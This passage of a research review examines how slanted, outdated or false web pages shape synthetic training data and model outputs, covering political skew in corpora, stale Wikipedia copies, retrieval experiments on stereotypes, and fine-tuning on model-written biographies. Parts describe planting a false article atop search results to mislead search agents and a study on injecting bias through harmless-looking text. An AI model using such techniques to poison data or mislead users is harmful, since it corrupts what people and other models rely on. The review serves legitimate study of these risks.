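The evidence that the text itself skews left seems stronger than the evidence for how much it skews, because the C4 study also found a leftward skew. But both studies used language models as judges, and models with similar leanings could make similar mistakes.

### Where the slant in the fine-tuning set could come from

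Web pages appear to play only a small part in OLMo 3's fine-tuning set, so the ratio of 6.28 may not show that they passed their slant on to training examples. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write responses. Live web pages enter through about 6,600 examples in which an agent built on GPT-5 searched the web to answer a question. By comparison, the set has 200,000 examples in which language models simulated the use of software tools.

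Bias in generated data may come from the model that writes it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked 32 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. Every model's answers placed it to the left of the court's moderate conservatives, such as Chief Justice John Roberts. A model with such leanings could write a left-leaning answer to a neutral question even when given no web page.

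The choice of prompts could have the same effect. Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic, and some of the groups in the fine-tuning set centre on words such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "inclusive". The documents in these groups look like replies to offensive requests. If a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group and the model explains why stereotypes do damage, the classifier may well count the reply as left-leaning. A dataset with many such requests would then look slanted even if its answers on taxes and migration were balanced.

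People also shape the data directly by writing the prompts, and developers decide which ones to keep. Companies hire annotators to mark answers as good or bad, which Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* names as a possible source of models' opinions. The audit counted finished documents, so we can't tell from it how much each of these causes contributed.

### What the match between data and models shows

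Ceron and colleagues went on to compare the slant of each dataset with the opinions of the model trained on it. They used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, and gave each dataset a score for each policy:

*stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)*

RefinedWeb had 839 documents supporting environmental protection and 217 opposing it, which gives a score of 0.59. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, which help people find the party closest to their views. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 wordings, collected 30 answers to each wording, and averaged the answers into scores from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

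The average correlation between the datasets' scores and the models' scores was 0.88, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. It was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo 3 after fine-tuning. For Pythia, an older model trained on the Pile, it was 0.66, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out a correlation of zero. Pythia also gave many unusable answers.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each policy, so even a figure of 0.88 is not strong evidence that models absorb their data's opinions. The thousands of answers make those points more precise but don't add new ones. The choice of policies also makes a high correlation likely. Supporting four of them, such as a larger welfare state, counts as left-leaning, and supporting the other four, such as limits on migration, counts as right-leaning. A left-leaning model will mostly have positive scores on welfare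 and the environment and negative scores on migration limits and free markets, and so will a left-leaning dataset, whether or not one caused the other. An imaginary model that took an equally firm left-leaning position on all eight policies would have a correlation of 0.91 with the scores calculated from RefinedWeb's published counts, compared with 0.88 for Falcon 2, the real model trained on RefinedWeb.

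The correlation therefore adds little to the finding that the data and the models both lean left. It also can't show which dataset matters, because the four pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Ceron and colleagues say that their result does not establish causation, and they tested only English.

Their comparison of training stages is more informative. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and its positions mostly pointed the same way as later, though more weakly, so the leaning evidently did not begin with fine-tuning. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) used different tests on other models and also found that models fresh from pre-training leaned left, but more mildly than finished chatbots. He cautions that the unfinished models often produce incoherent text, which may hide some of their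 leaning.

A second audit used more data points. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) searched five corpora for documents with keywords matching 32 US Supreme Court cases, and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. Two versions of an earlier OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. Here too, a correlation doesn't identify the source, because several models also correlated with corpora that their developers had not used, or were not known to have used.

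The two audits differ on the later stages of training. Ceron and colleagues report some of their highest correlations there, while Xu and colleagues report no significant correlation between models' views on the court cases and their post-training data. The difference may come from the questions used, since post-training datasets contain little political text and few examples are likely to concern a particular Supreme Court case.

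### Should a corpus be balanced?

People who accept the counts may still disagree about what a developer should do with them. One possible standard is to have equal numbers on each side. Another is to follow the evidence, whichever side it favours. Under a third, developers need only document what a corpus contains and let others judge it.

Ceron and colleagues reject equal numbers as a goal. They think real political neutrality is out of reach, and that giving every opinion the same opportunity could mean including defences of Nazism, which would conflict with constitutions or human rights. They want developers to publish the composition of their data so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its sources. Xu and colleagues also favour documentation, in "datasheets" that list a dataset's sources, filters and known biases, and want the law to require independent audits.

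Rozado thinks developers should correct the skew in their models' output. If most AI systems lean the same way, he argues, society will have fewer perspectives to draw on when it faces complex problems. The public may also split into people who treat AI-generated text as authoritative and people who see it as a tool of manipulation. In his report, which was also published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, he asks developers to put factual accuracy first and to stay neutral on "most lawful normative issues". This would exclude some of the extreme opinions that worry Ceron and colleagues, but someone would still have to decide which issues are factual and which are matters of value.

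To include equal numbers of documents for and against environmental protection, a developer using RefinedWeb would have to discard about three quarters of the supporting documents or repeat the opposing ones about four times. Repetition would give extra weight to objections about a policy's cost, but also to any denials that the planet is warming. Evidence can settle whether the planet is warming, but not whether the state should pay for everyone's childcare, because people who agree on the costs and benefits may still disagree about who should pay. Equal treatment makes more sense for questions like the one about childcare, and a developer who turns web pages into answers could set out both positions in the same answer.

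Documentation avoids these decisions but leaves the slant unchanged. A datasheet for a whole corpus also won't show the slant of the pages a developer retrieves on one subject.

Developers can also aim for balance in a model's answers without balancing its data. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes a test in which Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics and used AI graders to score how even-handed the responses were. Among models that have since been replaced, scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers probably all used much of the same web text, so the gap suggests that later training can substantially change how a model handles politics.

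### Old text in new crawls

A page's age is less open to argument than its politics, but it can be just as hard to measure. Auditors of C4 used dates from the Internet Archive, but these don't show which version of a page's text the corpus contains.

Wikipedia offers a way around this because it keeps every past version of its articles. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They searched several training corpora for similar documents and compared each match with every version by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. If the closest version differed by less than 20%, they dated the document to that version's month.

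RedPajama, an open corpus, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents that researchers matched in the corpus were versions from before 2023. The figure may be lower for articles that change less from year to year, and most sentences in an old version can still be correct.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models trained on such data by measuring how well each model predicted each monthly version. The RedPajama model did best on versions from around mid-2019, almost four years before the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. A user who knew only the official cutoff date would expect the model's knowledge to be much more recent.

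Old text gets into recent crawls in several ways. Some pages, like the pharmacist's post, stay online without updates. Other sites copy Wikipedia articles and never refresh them, so RefinedWeb contains Wikipedia text even though its developers excluded Wikipedia's own site. Developers also pool crawls from different years, and their deduplication programs miss many near-copies. In C4, Cheng and colleagues found two documents that differed only in spacing.

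Repeated crawling does not solve the problem, because a crawler can only collect what is on the page. If nobody has corrected a page since 2012, the crawler saves the 2012 text again under a new date. Common Crawl derives each month's list of addresses from its existing database. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) found that its crawls from 2020 to 2025 fit a model with a stable core of sites that appear in every crawl and others that appear only in some. The study tracks which sites recur, not how old their text is.

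Some old copies are also becoming harder to replace. Since AI companies began to collect training data, many website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages whose sites had barred Common Crawl by August 2025. The old copies remain in the dataset, but Common Crawl can no longer fetch corrected versions.

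The restrictions may also affect how reliable the training data is. Among news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55.4% block OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused the fall, but if the trend continues, developers who use only recent pages could end up with less reliable text.

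A filter on crawl dates can therefore let through text that is many years old. Multiple versions of an article cause another problem. Suppose a developer retrieves five copies of an article about a football club, and four of them predate the arrival of its current manager. A model that generates examples from each copy separately will probably write four with the wrong name and one with the right name, all in the present tense. A filter for near-identical examples may then keep only one, which will probably be outdated unless the filter takes dates into account.

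## Experiments on how retrieved pages change generated text

A slanted or outdated page affects training data only if it changes what the generating model writes. Researchers have tested this mostly with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model answers a user instead of writing training examples. Both uses put retrieved text in the prompts of the same kinds of models, so an effect on answers probably has the same direction in training examples. For example, if stereotyped documents make answers more stereotyped, they are likely to make training examples more stereotyped too.

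Retrieved pages may have a much larger or smaller effect in RAG experiments than in training-data pipelines such as CRAFT. In a RAG experiment, the researchers choose the question, and the retrieved documents may not answer it. CRAFT has the model base its question on the page, so the page should contain the answer. RAG systems also tend to supply several documents, while CRAFT supplies one page. The published pipelines closest to the RAG experiments are WebR's last step, in which a model revises its own draft after reading a page, and the examples in OLMo 3's fine-tuning set that a web-searching agent produced.

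### Stereotyped sentences and ordinary pages

In the most tightly controlled test, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, collected 64,142 sentences from datasets about stereotypes. Some state a stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", and others reverse it. Sixteen models then answered questions from BBQ, a standard test of social bias, with ten retrieved sentences in the prompt. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". The researchers scored such questions as follows and expressed the result as a percentage:

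*bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers*

When the sentences were all stereotypes, gender bias rose in all 16 models. The score went from 2.1 to 9.7 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and from −0.5 to 12.2 for the largest Qwen2.5 chat model, which had shown almost no bias without documents. In the paper's own figures, reversed stereotypes lowered the score in 13 of the models and raised it slightly in the other three, including o4-mini, although the paper reports a decrease in every model.

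The documents had much less influence when the question itself stated the missing fact, for instance that the man was taking the notes. In that case o4-mini's score barely moved, from −4.6 to −3.8, although three of the 16 models still shifted significantly towards the stereotype. A page's slant therefore seems to matter most when the available facts don't settle the answer. This can also happen in data generation, when a model writes a question that the page only partly answers.

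Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, criticise earlier studies for using documents of only one or two sentences. They retrieved five 250-word passages from either Wikipedia or C4, CRAFT's main source. Their main score reflects how much more probability a model assigns to a stereotyped word than to its alternative. For Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 2.72 without documents to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4. Of the ten types of bias they measured, only socio-economic bias increased.

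The result reversed when the model had to reason step by step before answering. The score was 2.77 without documents, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with C4. Parihar and Cheng attribute this to the reasoning, but reasoning alone hardly changed the overall score, so the combination of reasoning and documents seems to be responsible. They ran each experiment only once. If the finding is replicated, it is relevant to datasets such as SYNTH, where a model writes out its reasoning with source passages in its prompt.

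The kind of text retrieved may explain why these two studies found different results. Most ordinary passages have little to do with a given stereotype and may give the model other material to work with, while a collection of stereotypes pushes every answer the same way. A developer who retrieves pages on a contested subject will probably see an effect somewhere in between, depending on how one-sided those pages are.

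### Why screened documents can still raise bias

Screening the documents first seems an obvious precaution. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, an early study of the problem, tested three levels of it. At the first level, nobody screens the collection. At the second, someone removes well-known biases, such as those about race and gender, but overlooks others. At the third, the collection contains only documents that count as fair. The researchers used two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on three tasks:

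| Task | Fair documents | Biased documents |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether an American student's reading score was high or low | Student records | Records altered so that every girl scored high and every boy low |
| Answer BBQ questions | Scenarios that contain the evidence, followed by the correct answer | Scenarios without the evidence, followed by the stereotyped answer |
| Continue a conversation | Dialogues that an automatic rater scored below 0.1 for toxicity | Dialogues that it scored above 0.5 |

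For the first level, Hu and colleagues raised the share of biased documents from zero to 100% in steps of 20 points and retrieved five documents for each query. Answers generally became more biased as the share rose, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers. At the second level, biased documents about one subject made answers about another more biased. GPT-4o gave more biased answers to several kinds of question about race when the collection contained biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation, even though every document about race was fair.

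At the third level, all four models were less fair on the student task with fully screened documents than with no documents. On BBQ, the two GPT models became more biased about age, gender and socio-economic status.

Hu and colleagues think retrieved documents make a model more confident, so that it says "I do not know" less often and gives more biased answers instead. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same loss of caution. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two Wikipedia articles, one about a woman and one about a man, was relevant to a topic. When neither was, the model correctly answered "neither" 51.9% of the time without retrieval, but only 21.6% with five retrieved documents.

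A loss of caution can raise the bias score even if the model's preferences stay the same. On questions that lack the necessary evidence, Hu and colleagues calculate:

*bias = share of questions not answered "unknown" × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)*

Suppose that a model names a person in 10 of 100 answers, and that six of those 10 fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.02. With documents in the prompt, it names a person in 50 answers, and 30 of those fit the stereotype. The score rises fivefold to 0.50 × 0.2, or 0.10, although 60% of the answers that name someone fit the stereotype in both cases. Users do get more stereotyped answers, 30 instead of six. A training set made from these answers would also contain more stereotypes, but they would make up the same share of the answers that name someone.

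This can't explain the student task, because its prompt allows only "high" or "low" as answers. A more likely cause is that the fair records kept the students' real scores. Girls outscored boys in reading on that year's test, so accurate records would lead a model to predict high scores for girls more often. That would be rated unfair under statistical parity, one of the study's measures, which requires equal shares of "high" predictions for both sexes.

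The design of the BBQ documents suggests another cause. Each fair document describes a scenario much like the test questions and ends with a definite answer. A model given five such documents may imitate them and name somebody too. In some BBQ scenarios the evidence points to the stereotyped person, so a document can pass the screening and still report that the older of two people was the forgetful one. If the retriever supplies that document for a question about a different older person, the model may apply the same answer to that person.

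Two further tests could distinguish these causes. If unrelated documents of the same length also raised the bias, the presence of text in the prompt would be enough to raise it. If fair documents ending in "there is no way to tell" lowered the bias, the models would probably be imitating the answers in the documents. Screening could still help whatever the cause, because the models generally did worse as the share of biased documents rose.

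Hu and colleagues also tried four changes to how the system finds and prepares documents, all tested on biased documents only. Bias fell most when GPT-3.5 summarised the retrieved text first, which is encouraging for document-grounded synthesis because it also condenses its sources. But their main measure here was toxicity, and a summary can drop offensive wording while keeping the claim behind it. Summaries also lowered bias scores on BBQ, which is better evidence that they can affect more than tone.

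### Small models, large models and two fixes

Developers often use small models to generate training examples because they cost less to run. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that small models can be especially sensitive to retrieved pages. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, such as "Blacks never tell the truth". Each model answered first with no documents and then with three retrieved passages, either from Wikipedia or from web pages found by a search engine.

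Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 2.3% of the sentences without web pages and up to 57.1% when given them. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 5.9% to as much as 25.0%. Llama 3 70B agreed slightly less often when given documents. The researchers conclude that retrieval tends to make small models less fair and large ones fairer.

They also conclude that the choice of retriever makes little difference, but their figures for the smallest model contradict this. With web pages, Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 40.7% of the sentences when the retriever was BM25, which matches words, and with 57.1% when it was Contriever, which compares lists of numbers as CRAFT's retriever does. Agreement was lower with Wikipedia, at 16.7% for BM25 and 43.1% for Contriever.

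Every sentence in the test was a stereotype, so a small model that gets confused by a long prompt and says "yes" to everything would look extremely prejudiced. The source dataset pairs each sentence with a less stereotyped version, so researchers could check for this by asking about those too.

*The Other Side of the Coin* proposes two fixes. FairFT retrains the retriever. For each query, the retriever fetches 20 documents, and a language model reads them one at a time. Each document gets a weight that depends on how probable it makes the expected fair answer:

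*weight ∝ exp(probability of the fair answer / 0.1)*

Dividing by 0.1 widens the differences between the documents' weights. A document that gives a probability of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that gives 0.6. Training then moves the retriever's scores for the documents towards these weights.

FairFilter uses the generating model to check each retrieved document, without changing the retriever. In the first pass, the model removes documents that could introduce bias. In the second, it restores any that are essential for answering the query.

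The table shows the percentage of stereotypes that each model agreed with when given web pages retrieved by Contriever. The FairFT column shows the results with a retriever that the researchers trained on the judgements of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Model | No documents | Documents | Documents with FairFT | Documents with FairFilter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 57.1 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
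| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 22.6 | 23.3 | 25.6 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

FairFilter works very well for two of the small models but makes Mistral 7B, the model that writes CRAFT's examples, slightly worse. Neither fix does much for the large models, which have less to gain. FairFilter reduces accuracy only slightly on a separate set of factual questions. For Llama 3 8B, the share of correct answers falls from 21.4% to 21.0%.

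FairFilter may succeed largely by removing documents, since its best scores are close to those with no documents. *The Other Side of the Coin* describes a case in which the query was a sentence linking a Black woman to soul food. The retriever found a page on the dish's origins in the cabins of enslaved people, with first-hand accounts collected in the 1930s. With this page included, the model's output agreed with the stereotype. When FairFilter removed the page, the output objected to the stereotype. But the page was legitimate Black history. A developer who applied the same filter to source pages might lose much of what a corpus contains about the groups the filter is meant to protect.

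FairFT is harder to adapt because it requires the fair answer to every training query. Those answers are easy to supply when the right response is always to reject a stereotype, but a developer generating new questions from pages doesn't have them.

A large model also offers little protection when the retrieved documents contain stereotypes. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, gender bias still rose by almost 13 points in the largest Qwen2.5 chat model, which has 72 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at ignoring stereotypes that an ordinary page only evokes than at resisting stereotypes that a page states.

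### Adding up the slant of several documents

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how several slanted documents together affect a model's answer. They wrote questions with two acceptable answers, one from each side. For example, one answer to a political question about animal farming stressed personal choice and rural jobs, and the other stressed environmental harm. For a question about influential philosophers, the answers were Plato and Susanne Langer. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose an answer based on the documents in the prompt.

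The bias score runs from −1, when a model always picks the liberal answer or the man, to 1, when it always picks the conservative answer or the woman. The researchers controlled which side supplied the document at each position in the prompt, and found that a weighted sum predicted the score well:

*output bias = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ + the model's own bias + error*

Each *b* is the average slant of the documents in one position, on the same scale from −1 to 1, and each *w* measures how strongly the model responds to that position.

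To take an invented example, suppose that a model has weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for three positions and a bias of −0.2 of its own. If every prompt begins with a conservative document (1) and continues with two liberal ones (−1 each), the prediction is:

*0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.2 = −0.1*

If the model never refuses, it will pick the conservative answer 45% of the time. Reordering the same three documents so that the conservative one comes last changes the sum to −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.7 and lowers the share of conservative answers to 15%.

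The estimated weights vary by model. On political questions, the first documents had the most weight for Llama, while the weights for Qwen were more even. Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on arrangements of documents they had not used to estimate the weights, and it accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in political bias. For Gemma on gender questions with five documents, it accounted for only about 40%. The formula assumes that each document acts independently, so it would not capture the effect of one page refuting a claim in the page before it.

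The experiment also measured the retriever's own contribution to bias, which few studies do. About 75% of the biographies in the collection described men, but biographies of men made up 90% of the top results for questions that favoured neither sex. The retriever therefore roughly tripled the odds that a biography described a man, from about 3:1 in the collection to 9:1 in the top results. Llama showed little gender bias without documents (−0.07) but scored −0.80 when given the top result. On political questions, where the collection was balanced, the top document reduced Llama's leftward lean from −0.72 to −0.30.

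These figures fit the idea that documents reduce caution, but reduced caution doesn't explain all the changes in bias. The Mistral model refused to choose on 65.5% of political questions without documents and never refused with one document. Llama never refused in either condition, so the large changes in its bias must have come from the documents' content.

Zhao and colleagues use the formula to choose and order documents, with a method they call FARO. It adjusts each document's relevance score according to its slant and the weight of the position it would occupy:

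*adjusted score = relevance − c × w × a*

Here *a* is 1 or −1, depending on the document's side, and *c* sets how much weight balance gets relative to relevance. FARO tries 81 settings and keeps the most relevant selection with a predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the bias the researchers observed with three documents per question. A relevance of 1 means FARO kept the three most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 would mean it kept the three least relevant.

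| Model | Political bias before and after | Relevance | Gender bias before and after | Relevance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 → −0.06 | 0.995 | −0.76 → −0.08 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.18 → −0.14 | 1.000 | −0.47 → −0.10 | 0.848 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36 → 0.04 | 0.910 | −0.62 → −0.04 | 0.852 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47 → 0.05 | 0.809 | −0.65 → −0.08 | 0.836 |

Relevance, meaning similarity to the question, falls most where FARO has the most bias to correct. Qwen leaned strongly to the left even without documents (−0.80), so FARO had to skip relevant liberal documents to offset the model's bias. For gender, the collection had few biographies of women to choose from. The researchers did not test whether less relevant documents led to worse answers.

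When a pipeline supplies one page at a time, page order doesn't matter, and a developer could balance a dataset by choosing how many pages to use from each side. SYNTH's answering model receives two passages, so their order might affect its answers. FARO's target suits only questions with two acceptable answers. If one side is wrong, the system would have to rank documents by the reliability of their sources instead.

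### Whether models notice an unreliable site

Models could in principle resist false pages by recognising untrustworthy sites. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests this using four small internets invented by GPT-5, so that models' existing knowledge doesn't affect the results. These contain 77 websites and 15,476 articles about fictional laws, companies and events. Shah and Ozgur made 43% of the sites unreliable, with credibility scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and gave the rest scores between 0.6 and 0.9.

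Six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 then answered 587 questions, ten times each. The models could search, read articles and repeat both steps up to 100 times. The search results gave each article's title, a snippet and the site's name, but not its credibility score. In half of the trials, the researchers placed one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search results, without removing any of the true articles.

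With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost everything wrong even without the article, so their results can't be used to measure its effect.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites gave the true figure, $2.5 million. One false article, on a site with a conspiratorial tone, gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and dismissed the true figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. In some trials, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

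The models did little extra checking when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the article and 6.45 without it. The models' accuracy fell sharply, but their stated confidence stayed high. The prompt had instructed them to "be skeptical" and to compare sources where possible, so a general warning of this kind is evidently not enough.

People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the four worlds, they answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. They saw each question in both conditions, which may have helped them. Still, their results show that the articles contained enough evidence to find the correct answers.

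The study doesn't directly measure whether models can tell good sites from bad ones, because the models weren't asked to rate sites. A model might notice that a site looks dubious and still use its figure. The test was also harsh, since few real pages contain a false answer written to fit one exact question. Newer models may do better. On real subjects, models can also draw on what they learned in training, which might help them reject a false claim.

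In other ways, generating training data is harder than this test. The agents in the test could check other sources, which a model in a pipeline like CRAFT's cannot do. OLMo 3's developers used a searching agent for some examples, but it was built on GPT-5. Although GPT-5 was the most accurate model in Shah and Ozgur's test, it still gave a wrong answer more than 80% of the time when a false article came first.

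## Experiments that fine-tune models on biased synthetic data

Training a model on slanted text written by another model may pass the slant on. Two studies test this by having a language model write short professional biographies, training a model on them, and measuring how the trained model treats men and women. Both studies also use human-written biographies crawled from the web, so the results depend partly on those pages.

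### The web biographies behind both studies

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from 16 Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2018. Their program searched for lines that began with a name and then gave one of 28 professions. The dataset has 118,400 biographies of professors but only 1,406 of rappers. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They hid the first sentence of each biography and trained classifiers to predict the profession from the rest.

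Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which used only the presence of words, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see an even smaller share of women than there is on the web. In most professions, the classifiers did worse on whichever gender was in the minority.

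Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Two other classifiers still predicted a person's gender correctly from the remaining text 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the remaining clues were words such as "husband" and "mother". Men and women may also specialise in different work within a profession, or describe the same work differently.

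Choosing only reliable sources would not remove this kind of bias, because a model trained on accurate biographies can still learn that a surgeon is probably a man.

### Training on biographies that a model wrote

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mixed human-written examples with synthetic ones and changed the proportions. They call the synthetic share the bias ratio:

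*bias ratio = model-written examples / all training examples*

The experiments tested ratios of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The ratio is the share of the data that a model wrote. Its name is a little misleading, because the ratio doesn't measure how slanted that text is.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to generate synthetic examples, then fine-tuned the same model on a mix of synthetic and human-written examples. For gender, they used 3,600 training examples about architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. The human-written ones came from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers of men and women. For culture, they used 2,833 examples based on international opinion surveys and had the model answer survey questions as a person from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture.

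Li and colleagues distinguish six types of bias according to how the prompt describes people. The table shows the versions for biographies.

| How the prompt identifies people | One person ("contextual") | Two people compared ("contrastive") |
|---|---|---|
| One trait ("single explicit") | A female professor | A woman and a man who are professors at the same university |
| Several traits ("intersectional explicit") | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Two colleagues, each with an age, gender and culture |
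| A name only ("implicit") | A person called João | Two colleagues called João and María |

When the prompt described two people, the model had to write about "the outstanding one", so it had to pick a favourite. A seventh, neutral prompt gave only the profession. None of the prompts asked for a stereotype, so any stereotypes came from what the model associates with a gender, a culture or a name. (*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, from 2026, deals with people who inject bias on purpose through harmless-looking text.)

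The trained model then did three tasks related to gender. It named the profession in 1,800 biographies, recommended salaries, and picked the best candidate from eight names, one male and one female from each of four cultures. Synthetic biographies of every type, at every ratio, raised its accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men, so the pay gap widened, except with the data from prompts that compared two names. In the hiring task, the model picked Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often, and Spanish men gained more than Spanish women.

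Li and colleagues suggest that men dominate the text from which the model first learned about these professions. The numbers of men and women in the synthetic data do not explain the result. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineering, yet accuracy on women's biographies fell. A developer who checked the dataset only by counting men and women would have missed the problem.

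The most harmful types were explicit comparisons between two people and prompts that gave a single name. The second finding needs some caution because the single-name prompt, as printed, doesn't mention a profession, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched these biographies to professions. If some were matched to the wrong profession, they would have harmed the model for reasons unrelated to gender.

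### Small biased shares that helped

The cultural experiments had more mixed results. Li and colleagues tested the trained models on 16 sets of posts and comments, 16,980 items in all. On tasks they considered directly related to bias, such as spotting misogyny or homophobia, the models got worse as the synthetic share grew. On less related tasks, such as spotting spam or vulgar language, a synthetic share of 10% or 20% generally improved the scores for all four cultures, and even a 50% share helped for Spanish.

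The researchers think the additional data may have helped the model generalise. But their division of tasks into "direct" and "indirect" is rough. One "indirect" test uses tweets that its creators collected to study misogyny, and two "direct" tests only require the model to judge whether a comment is insulting. So how closely a task relates to bias may not fully explain the results.

Still, the result means a rise in general test scores doesn't rule out inherited bias. A developer who added 10% synthetic data, saw better spam detection and stopped testing would conclude the data was good. The published tests of CRAFT and WebR don't check for inherited bias either.

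Bias also appeared in writing tasks. The researchers asked for stories about characters with names from the four cultures and measured the share of negative adjectives. With synthetic data in the training set, this share was smaller in stories about Spanish characters, but it was larger in stories about Arabic characters when synthetic data made up 20% or 50% of the set.

### Models that moved the other way

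The direction of the gender effect depended on the model. In their largest experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. The salaries it recommended fell for men and rose for women, and it picked men for jobs less often. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had already trained the model to avoid discriminating against women, and that the synthetic text strengthened this tendency.

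As with Llama, pay gaps widened in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the gap was generally greater in larger models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model moved in the opposite direction, favouring women in both pay and hiring. DeepSeek made it by further training a Qwen model on the output of a larger model, so the result suggests that later training can matter more than a model's basic design.

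One possible explanation for all these results is that training a model on its own text pushes it further in the direction it already leans. If so, two developers could give the same web pages to different models and get datasets slanted in opposite directions. But Li and colleagues mainly trained each model on its own output. Developers often use a large model to write data for a smaller one, which may not lean the same way.

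### Three remedies

Li and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the effect during fine-tuning. The first, the token method, puts a warning in front of each synthetic example, saying that the text may contain bias. The second, the mask method, replaces names and cultural labels with a placeholder and turns "he" and "she" into "they". The third, the loss method, changes the quantity that training tries to minimise. It represents each example as a list of numbers taken from the model's last layer, and adds a penalty:

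*penalty = (average of human-written examples − average of synthetic examples)²*

The penalty is zero when the two averages match, so training pushes the model to represent both kinds of text in a similar way.

| Remedy | Where it worked best | Where it did little or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Naming professions; salary recommendations | Hiring, except for a modest gain at a 5% ratio; most cultural tasks |
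| Mask | Low ratios, especially 5%; explicit comparisons between cultures | Higher ratios; bias without obvious labels |
| Loss | Salary recommendations; hiring at ratios of 5% to 20%; explicit comparisons | Hiring at a 50% ratio for some types; cultural answers that already resembled the human ones |

The effects were small enough to leave some doubt. The p-values for the token, mask and loss methods were 0.036, 0.049 and 0.022. All are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but none is below the threshold of about 0.017 set by a strict correction for testing three methods at once.

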